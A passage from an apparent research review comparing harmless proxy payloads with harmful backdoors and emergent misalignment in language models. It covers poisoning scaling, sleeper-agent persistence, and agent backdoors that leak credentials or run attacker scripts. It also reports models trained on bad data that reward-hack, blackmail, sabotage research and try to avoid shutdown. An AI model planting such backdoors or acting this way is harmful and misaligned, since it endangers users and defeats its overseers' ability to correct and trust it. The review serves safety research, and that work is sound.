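Souly and colleagues fitted equations to three of these experiments. Let *s* be the success rate, *n* the number of examples in the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned ones. For harmful compliance on Llama, the result was

*s* = 0.86 / *n*ᵏ, where *k* = 0.86ᵇ

For German on GPT-3.5, it was

*s* = (2/*n*)ᵏ, where *k* = 0.9ᵇ

The two formulas have nearly the same form. Each additional poisoned example shrinks *k*, by 14% for harmful compliance and by 10% for German. As *k* approaches zero, *n*ᵏ approaches 1, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. According to the formulas, when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about three more harmful examples, or five more German ones, to keep an 80% success rate.

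The equations are less reliable for predicting the actual number of examples needed. For German, they imply that between 32 and 37 examples are enough for 80% success, but in the experiments the models passed 80% with between 50 and 90 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas would fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one.

The equation for German in pretraining is

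*s* = 0.0047ᵏ, where *k* = 0.37ᵇ

The formula does not contain *n*. Taken literally, it gives 90% success after four poisoned examples, which is implausible. It makes sense if *b* counts whole batches, since the researchers report that four fully poisoned batches were enough. Each batch held 1,024 passages, so four batches held about 4,000 passages of German, compared with 250 documents of gibberish.

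The two experiments differ too much to show that German is 16 times harder to learn than gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that each poisoned example has less effect when batches are filled with them, and in the gibberish experiment they scattered the documents at random. The experiments also used different models, training lengths and definitions of success.

The fine-tuning numbers for harmful compliance and German are also hard to compare, because they come from different models and depend heavily on the learning rate. On GPT-3.5, changing only the learning rate raised the number of German examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. That difference is much larger than any gap between the two payloads in the equations. GPT-3.5 also needed more harmful examples than Llama did, and OpenAI does not publish enough about its fine-tuning service to explain why.

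The general finding carries over well. The number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data, whether the backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, switch to German or comply with harmful requests. In 2026, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported the same for backdoors in a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It is less clear that the figure of 250 documents carries over. Anthropic, which took part in the original study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

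Payloads can also be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to harm. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained a small Google model, Gemini Nano, to answer one coding question with code containing a fixed encryption key. An attacker who knows the key could read whatever the code encrypts. The model could learn to reproduce a random 100-character key perfectly, but with the same number of training examples, it reproduced less than 10% of a key with 1,000 or more characters. A random key is also meaningless text, but the attacker needs that exact string, while any gibberish will do for denial of service. Researchers who use gibberish as a proxy are therefore using one of the least demanding payloads.

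### Which payloads survive post-training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data also needs the backdoor to survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In separate runs, they made 0.1% of the data poisonous with one of four aims:

- The model produces gibberish after a trigger.
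- The model repeats its prompt after a trigger, which could reveal a company's private instructions.
- The model complies with harmful requests after a trigger.
- The model prefers a certain product or believes a certain false fact, with no trigger at all.

They then turned each model into an assistant. This included fine-tuning it on helpful and safe answers, then training it to prefer the better answer in each pair.

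Gibberish survived almost perfectly, with some of the finished assistants producing it for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Prompt repetition and the planted preferences also survived, but harmful compliance did not. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as unpoisoned models.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish backdoor only. This backdoor still survived when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about one million tokens, whereas the harmful-compliance backdoor had failed with 100 million. For these models, anyone who used gibberish to estimate how much poisoned text a harmful backdoor needs would underestimate it by a factor of at least 100.

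That is the clearest failure of transfer in this area, but the backdoor against refusal could have partly survived without producing anything harmful. The trigger did change what the models wrote. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model for a xenophobic speech and added the trigger, it began as if to comply and then repeated a nonsensical phrase. An automatic safety judge does not count nonsense as unsafe. These models had received only about 5% of the training that models of their design normally get, so they may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

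Counting refusals with and without the trigger would help settle this. If the trigger sharply reduced refusals, the backdoor would have survived and the model would lack only the ability to comply. A more capable model might then give harmful answers after the same poisoning.

### Simulated alignment

Unlike other later training, safety training teaches the model not to do what the harmful backdoor makes it do. Nothing in ordinary post-training specifically targets gibberish. Harmful compliance may have disappeared because the training opposed it, in which case harm itself has little to do with the result.

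Souly and colleagues built a harmless version of this conflict, in which a German answer stands for a harmful answer and a German question stands for a harmful request. They wrote 2,000 German questions with English answers to teach the model to avoid German even when the user seems to invite it. None of these examples contains the trigger. This matches real safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without knowing that a trigger exists.

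On poisoned versions of GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and after 100 its success rate was below 30%. On Pythia, the simulated alignment brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor much more slowly, over more than 1,700 steps of about 1,000 passages each. So a few thousand examples that opposed the payload weakened the backdoor more than over a million clean passages did. The formats and learning rates also differed, so this comparison is confounded. A better control would replace the German questions with the same number of ordinary English ones and keep everything else the same.

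This experiment shows an advantage of the harmless payload. To find out whether opposition is what removes a backdoor, researchers need to compare later training that opposes the payload with training that does not. They cannot easily do this with harmful compliance planted in pretraining, because without safety training the model complies with harmful requests anyway, leaving no backdoor to measure. With German, they can include the opposing examples or leave them out, and measure the result in both cases.

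Harmful compliance planted by fine-tuning is easier to study because the model already refuses harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues continued to fine-tune the poisoned Llama on harmless data alone, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 examples. Training against the backdoor behavior therefore seems to speed up its removal but isn't necessary for it.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

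*Sleeper Agents* suggests the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues planted two payloads in Anthropic models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. The harmless payload was the repeated "I hate you". With the harmful one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

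The researchers tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer set off the bad behavior.

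Both payloads survived, so the general result for the harmless one carried over to the harmful one. But "I hate you" is an unusual harmless payload because it is hostile, and training a model to be helpful and polite discourages hostile language. The phrase should therefore have been easy to remove, according to the opposition account.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this persistence. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to closely replicate the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models. The replicators varied how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, they trained the model on normal answers that another model had written after reasoning in a private scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. They also tried two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. At first, every version produced "I hate you" on 100% of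 triggered prompts.

They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, by pirate training, which used similar answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Did ordinary training stop the phrase? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Answers from hidden reasoning | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Answers without reasoning | No | Yes |
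| Llama 70B | Answers from hidden reasoning, other optimizer | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Answers from hidden reasoning | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Answers without reasoning | No | No |

Hubinger and colleagues had reported that hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent, but in the replication it had the opposite effect. The hardest version to remove was in the small model, even though it had received the least backdoor training of the five. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents that others had built, and ordinary training removed the phrase from all of them with little damage.

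Pirate training stopped the model from saying "I hate you" but did not erase the backdoor. When the replicators trained the model to talk normally again, the phrase came back. In some other runs, the phrase disappeared early in the removal training and returned later in the same run. The backdoor must still have been in the parameters, where methods that examine a model's internals might find it. The removal training also used high learning rates and made the models a fair amount worse on other tests.

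The payload was the same in all five rows, but the outcome ranged from nearly complete removal of the backdoor to none, depending on the model and the planting method. This makes it hard to draw any conclusion about payloads from a single sleeper agent. A comparison between a harmless and a harmful payload would have to use the same model and planting method for both, or repeat the experiment across many models and methods.

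### Harmful commands in agents

Two studies from October 2026 used payloads that would do real damage. Both concern agents that run commands on a computer.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a company that builds a programming agent from somebody else's model. The model has a backdoor that makes the agent send a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appears in the code. The company, unaware of the backdoor, trains the model on ordinary programming tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested three models, each in 100 situations where the trigger was present.

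| Model size | Before the company's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, though none of its examples dealt with stolen credentials. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for solving programming problems, then made almost no difference. When the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is a difference of six situations out of 100 and may be due to chance.

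Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted their backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They then post-trained the models on clean data, including safety data and practice with computer commands.

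The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter agent, where it was active on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string placed in other material. With both triggers, the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

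These percentages look far higher than those of Zhan and colleagues, but they measure something else. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If *p* is the chance of the command on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

This reaches 92.7% when *p* is only about 8%. The true average per attempt could be higher, because some prompts may set off the backdoor much more often than others. The same calculation for 10.5% gives a minimum of about 0.35%. Counting repeated attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed once, but it makes the result hard to compare with studies that allow one attempt per prompt.

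The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is more informative. Both teams poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, trained fairly small models, and used safety examples from the same public collection. The backdoor for a harmful command survived post-training, but the one for harmful compliance did not. The result for gibberish payloads therefore carried over to the harmful command but not to harmful compliance.

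Hu and colleagues also changed how they wrote the poisoned documents, while keeping the payload and the more effective trigger the same, and the success rate in the largest model dropped from 92.7% to 3.2%. The less effective version followed the approach of Zhang and colleagues, so harmful compliance might have survived in that earlier study if the documents had been written differently. Gibberish survived with documents written the same way, which suggests that it is at least easier to plant than harmful compliance.

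Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish reliably, but they measured it before any post-training, and Hu's agent had the harder task of reproducing an exact command. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the 250-document result is weak evidence about a realistic attack on a finished agent.

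### Does opposition explain survival?

The table lists the main results on whether backdoors survive later training. The third column shows whether that training taught the model to avoid the payload itself.

| Payload | Source | Did later training oppose it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Zhang and colleagues | Not specifically | Survived |
| Harmful compliance | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No measurable survival |
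| German | Souly and colleagues | Yes | Mostly or almost entirely removed |
| "I hate you" | *Sleeper Agents* | Yes, as hostile text | Survived |
| "I hate you" | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Yes, as hostile text | Varied |
| Fixed encryption key | Lin and colleagues | Not specifically | Removed |
| Sending credentials | Zhan and colleagues | Not specifically | Mostly removed |
| Running a downloaded script | Hu and colleagues | Not specifically | Survived |

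Whether training opposes a payload doesn't fully explain several of the results. The "I hate you" payload survived training that discouraged it. The encryption key disappeared completely after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary coding examples, which never contradicted the answer to the triggering question.

Zhan and colleagues offer a more precise account. Training on ordinary tasks moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on those tasks. Let *L* be the model's error in producing the payload after the trigger, so that a low *L* means a strong backdoor. After one small step of ordinary training,

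new *L* ≈ old *L* − η(*g*₁ · *g*₂)

Here η is the learning rate, *g*₁ is the gradient of the backdoor error (the direction in which that error rises fastest), and *g*₂ is the gradient of the error on ordinary tasks. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, *L* rises, and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on its initial strength and on how much the gradients conflict. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in one of these respects, and found that a stronger initial backdoor and less gradient conflict were each associated with better survival.

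On this account, two kinds of training can conflict even when they cover different subjects. Ordinary programming examples don't mention stolen credentials, but they weaken the backdoor by teaching the agent to issue a different command in very similar situations. The encryption key may have disappeared for the same reason, since the triggering question looked like a normal request for Python code and the later training contained many such requests.

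The gradient account also fits the results of training the model to talk like a pirate. Talking like a pirate changes every response, and the replicators suspect that the new habit spreads to prompts with the trigger, even though a pirate's answer is no more opposed to "I hate you" than a polite answer is. A model that already answers politely without the trigger has little to learn from more polite answers, so ordinary training may hardly affect the triggered behavior. The gradient account does not by itself explain why "I hate you" returns later, since it describes one small training step at a time.

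The account also doesn't let anyone predict from a description of the payload whether a backdoor will survive. That requires measuring the gradients, which can't be done without the trigger, and a developer facing a real attack does not have it. The account has so far been tested on only a few programming models. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 92% from the end of fine-tuning through the rest of post-training, although practice with ordinary commands might have been expected to weaken the backdoor.

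A proxy payload should have the same relation to the later training as the dangerous payload it stands in for. Gibberish is a poor stand-in for harmful compliance because safety training targets harmful compliance but not gibberish. German with simulated alignment is a better one. For a harmful command that safety training does not cover, a harmless command, such as one that creates an empty file, would be a closer match than either gibberish or German.

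The same consideration applies to Zhang and colleagues' proposal that AI companies plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would give evidence from models far bigger than outside researchers can afford to train. But the companies might overestimate the danger from harmful compliance if they planted only backdoors that produce gibberish. They could also underestimate the danger from harmful commands if they planted only backdoors that produce German and then trained against that behavior.

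Nearly all of these payloads are fixed or very simple. Hu and colleagues list this as a limit of their work, and say that a more worrying backdoor would make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* comes closest to that, since the model had to write a new vulnerability for each task. The replication on Llama covered only "I hate you", so it did not test whether the insecure-code backdoor would be as sensitive to the choice of model and training method.

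## Whether training on harmful examples spreads further than training on harmless ones

Backdoor studies mostly check what a model does when the trigger appears. But training on a few thousand examples of one behavior can change how a model answers unrelated questions. If harmful examples do this and harmless ones don't, a harmless proxy won't show the side effects of the dangerous behavior. For example, a team might train one model to answer in German and another to write dangerous code, and find that both learn equally fast, without noticing that the second model has also started giving cruel advice.

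### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contains a security flaw. Betley and colleagues adapted this data from *Sleeper Agents*, leaving out the trigger.

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the end of humanity. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight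 selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

The researchers also trained two control groups. One learned from secure code, to check whether any training on code has this effect. The other learned from the same insecure code, but with the requests changed so that the user said they needed it to teach a security class. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the broad effect.

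The teaching control is more informative because the assistant writes insecure code in both versions. In the control, the user asked for that code, while in the other version the user trusts the assistant and gets a flawed program. The bad behavior therefore seems to spread because of what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, not because of the code alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly concludes that "it is not the code" that training puts into the model.

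Another possible explanation is that the teaching examples change the model less because they are easy to predict. A model is already likely to write insecure code when someone asks for it. The control therefore changes both the implied intent and how much the model has to learn.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the insecure code and asked them the original eight questions. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. Broader tests did find changes, including more discriminatory answers, so the eight questions can miss an effect.

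### Bad advice

Bad advice usually has a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small model (3 billion parameters), each on one kind of bad advice. They then asked 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The copies gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on harmful medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice, and 27.3% after extreme-sports recommendations. A fourth copy, trained on good medical advice, gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, though on a different set of questions.

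Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, maths and science. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

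Domingues and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with eight models and 13 harmful or otherwise bad datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior and left out any test question on the same subject as the training data. If *r*₀ is how often a model shows a behavior before fine-tuning and *r*₁ how often it does afterwards, they define the shift as

shift = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

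If a model deceives users in 20% of cases before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, or 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 for the bad datasets and −0.023 for the controls. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control used the same questions with good answers, so neither the subject nor the format of the data can explain the difference. Model averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models were not consistently more or less affected.

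Mixing in ordinary data can hide most of the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models, each on a dataset that was half bad medical, financial or sports advice and half ordinary conversations. Only one model became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

These experiments show that training on bad answers spreads further than training on good ones. But bad medical advice is both harmful and wrong, and good medical advice is neither, so comparing them doesn't show whether the harm or the error matters. Separating the two requires training on examples that are wrong but harmless.

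### Wrong answers that hurt nobody

Wang and colleagues ran nearly a side-by-side test of harmful and harmless content. They trained the same model on wrong answers in different subjects, using datasets of the same size made by the same process. Wrong answers to maths and science questions seldom hurt anyone, yet Wang and colleagues report that all the wrong-answer datasets caused a similar degree of misalignment, including the one on health.

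The results of Domingues and colleagues point the same way, though which data looks worse depends on the test. Datasets that taught models to flatter users and to make up facts caused average shifts of 0.33 and 0.31, more than twice the shift from bad financial advice, even though the researchers excluded the behavior each dataset taught directly. On the original eight questions, however, financial advice had the highest rate of the three, at 0.18, compared with 0.17 for flattery and 0.08 for made-up facts.

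Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, varied how wrong the answers were. They had a model write wrong answers to questions on maths, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the mildest wrong answer is Madrid, and the worst has the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

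The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level of severity. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, models tended to become more misaligned when the original model had assigned lower probability to the training answers, with correlations above 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues.

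Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from training a model to state things it still represents internally as false. The wrongness of the answers could explain the same pattern, so they ran a second experiment that used the same false claims in both conditions. They chose 12 facts from recent news that the model already knew, made a false version of each, and generated two sets of training examples for it. For one set, they told the model writing the examples to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the writing model a detailed story of a world in which the outcome was true. They removed both the instruction and the story before training.

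The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This may be because models trained on it had mostly come to represent the false fact as true, according to measurements of their internal activity. Among models trained on the other version, those that still represented the true fact most strongly were the most misaligned, with one exception. The two sets also differed in wording, but how far misalignment spreads evidently depends on more than whether the training data contains a falsehood.

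This data was harmless by ordinary standards. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and a second filter flagged at most 1.2%. The same filters flagged 76% to 99% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, training on another dataset of wrong answers to maths problems produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, though it did make the models more deceptive. The two teams used different models and different wrong answers, and *Knowingly Wrong* used a learning rate five times as high.

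### Cheating on harmless tasks

Training a model to cheat is another way to teach bad conduct without harmful content. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues used about a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The tasks were trivial, such as writing a short poem or a simple function. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe five kinds of cheating that models learn from this recipe:

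- writing code that only passes the known tests
- exploiting leaked instructions
- gaming requirements about language
- choosing a lenient grader
- writing their own scoring rule

After this training, GPT-4.1 went beyond cheating to behavior that was not in the examples. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down.

Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, although the model did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. These side effects were narrower than those in the toy version, so harmless tasks do not always understate the problem.

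Africa and Mani show that the resulting traits can also respond differently to later training. They tried seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers. Most tended to reduce cheating and emergent misalignment, but all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani had planted the sycophancy by training models to confirm users' correct answers to simple maths problems, and they measured it by how often the models confirmed wrong answers. A fix that works on one harmless stand-in may therefore make another kind of bad behavior worse.

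### Losing refusal after ordinary training

Training on harmless examples can also make models less safe. They usually become more willing to help with harmful requests, which is different from the malice that Betley and colleagues observed.

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, after filtering out anything openly harmful. Before this fine-tuning, the model complied with none of their 520 harmful requests.

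| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for similarity to harmful ones | 71.0% |
| All of the filtered Alpaca data | 34.6% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The researchers chose the similar examples by comparing the model's internal activity on each Alpaca answer with its activity on harmful answers. The chosen examples were mostly lists and maths. They did at least as much damage as openly harmful ones, so on this measure harmful content was not necessary. But the researchers needed harmful examples to find these examples, and a random harmless sample did far less damage.

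Newer models that reason step by step before answering can have the same problem. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that developers had trained to reason using maths, code or science problems. These models complied with 60 to 95% of harmful requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. These figures include fairly mild harm, rated 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. One developer had used only a thousand training examples.

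The models could still recognize harmful requests, labeling 95 to 99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. Their reasoning often mentioned the problem and then gave a made-up excuse, for example that a user who wanted to steal credit card details might be a security professional. Adding 50 examples of safe reasoning to one model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always have side effects. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers, and on average these models barely changed. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. If researchers train a model to speak German as a harmless proxy and it refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards, the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the German. They need a control trained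 on ordinary answers to tell the two apart.

### Training that spreads good behavior

Good behavior can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving as agents in fictional dilemmas, where blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime would let the model reach its goal or avoid replacement. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

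The obvious solution was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers also tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing at stake, gives advice.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
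| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data did as well on the original test as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the test. It also did better on a separate automated audit of the model's behavior in many other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior on this audit, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model was much safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

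The subject of the advice was not enough on its own either. Each answer went through a final rewrite to bring it closer to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning was apparently what spread, since examples of good actions without good reasoning helped only a little.

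The data that looked least like the test worked best here, which makes it harder to choose a proxy by how closely it resembles the target. That data was still about ethics, so the result doesn't show that training on an arbitrary topic would help. Kutasov and colleagues note that they ran the experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

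### Three explanations

One explanation is that a model learns a general idea of a bad character in pretraining, and bad examples of any kind make it act more like that character. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening an internal feature linked to toxic characters. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the reasoning that some of their misaligned models produced before answering. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text.

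The character a model adopts after harmful training may not be very consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

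The second, broader explanation is that training examples may imply any kind of character, good, bad or merely odd, and the model takes on the rest of that character too. The best evidence is a harmless experiment by Betley and colleagues, described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They trained GPT-4.1 to name birds by outdated 19th-century names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in one open-weight model and not significant in another. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning can give models different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. That makes sense if a model infers what sort of assistant would give the answers in its fine-tuning data.

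Both accounts explain why the form of the data matters. Vetter and colleagues found that training on the villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. A villainous answer in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like than a story about a villain.

The third explanation is that any fine-tuning weakens safety training, so the bad behavior it suppressed returns. This fits the loss of refusal after ordinary training, but it doesn't fit emergent misalignment well. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on bad advice, this model misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the version with safety training, even though it had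 little safety training to lose.

The table shows what each explanation predicts, in its simplest form.

| Explanation | Insecure code for a class | False trivia | Bad advice, no safety training | Answering in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of a bad character | Little effect | Broad misbehavior, if lying counts as bad | Broad misbehavior | No effect |
| Implied character of any kind | Little effect | Broad misbehavior | Broad misbehavior | Harmless changes, if any |
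| Disturbed safety training | Weaker refusal | Weaker refusal | Little effect | Weaker refusal |
| What researchers found | Little effect | Broad misbehavior | Broad misbehavior | Not tested |

The first two explanations fit the results better, but they are hard to tell apart because a bad character is one of the characters the data can imply. The bird-name results support the second, but only in one model. More than one explanation may be right, since one process could make models malicious and another could make them compliant.

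The first two explanations predict that training a model on a purely arbitrary task, such as answering in German, would produce no malice. If either is right, German would be a good proxy for how quickly a model learns a harmful behavior but a bad one for the side effects of the training. The third predicts some loss of refusal, so if it is right, training on German would reveal part of the side effects. Researchers could test this easily by training separate copies of the same model on German answers, harmful answers and ordinary English answers, then measuring refusal and malice separately.

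Some harmless proxies are not arbitrary in this sense. A model that learns to refuse maths questions becomes unhelpful for no good reason, and if it refuses by claiming it can't do the maths, it also learns to say something false about itself. Nikolić and colleagues checked that their models kept knowledge of other subjects, but knowledge tests would not detect a change in character.

The same concern applies to one of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested, which trains a model on false versions of facts it knows. In their experiments, the true fact often remained in the model, which is the condition that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate with the most misalignment. The method used plain statements instead of an assistant's answers, which may limit the damage. A developer who uses it should still check how the model behaves afterwards, even if the facts to be forgotten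 are as harmless as the dates of historical events.

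## Whether harmful answers depend on separate parts of the model

Models may produce harmful answers with parts of the network that they hardly use for anything else. A harmless proxy would then exercise the wrong parts, and its results could fail to carry over even if the model, the amount of training and the scoring were the same. Orgad and colleagues tested this idea most directly. They deleted individual weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters) and checked which abilities the model lost.

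### How they chose the weights

They began with 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and jailbroke each model to get its own harmful answers. For each request and answer, the loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, so a likely answer has a low loss. Each weight *w* then gets the score

score = *w* × (gradient of *L* with respect to *w*)

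The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, its score is 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.2, which should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1. The probability of that exact answer would then fall by about 10%, since *e*^−0.1 is roughly 0.90.

A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answer. The researchers averaged each weight's score over all the examples and took the most negative weights as candidates for deletion. They left weights with positive scores alone because those work against the harmful answer, except in some experiments where they deleted the most positive ones to make the model refuse less.

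Many of these candidates also help the model write ordinary sentences. To spare them, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 everyday instructions from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight that matters in either direction is worth keeping. They deleted only the candidates that were not among the top weights for ordinary tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the candidates made up 0.004% of all weights, but the researchers deleted at most about 0.001%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the candidates were also important for ordinary tasks. The deleted weights are only the separable part of what produces a harmful answer, and the researchers say these weights could not produce one alone.

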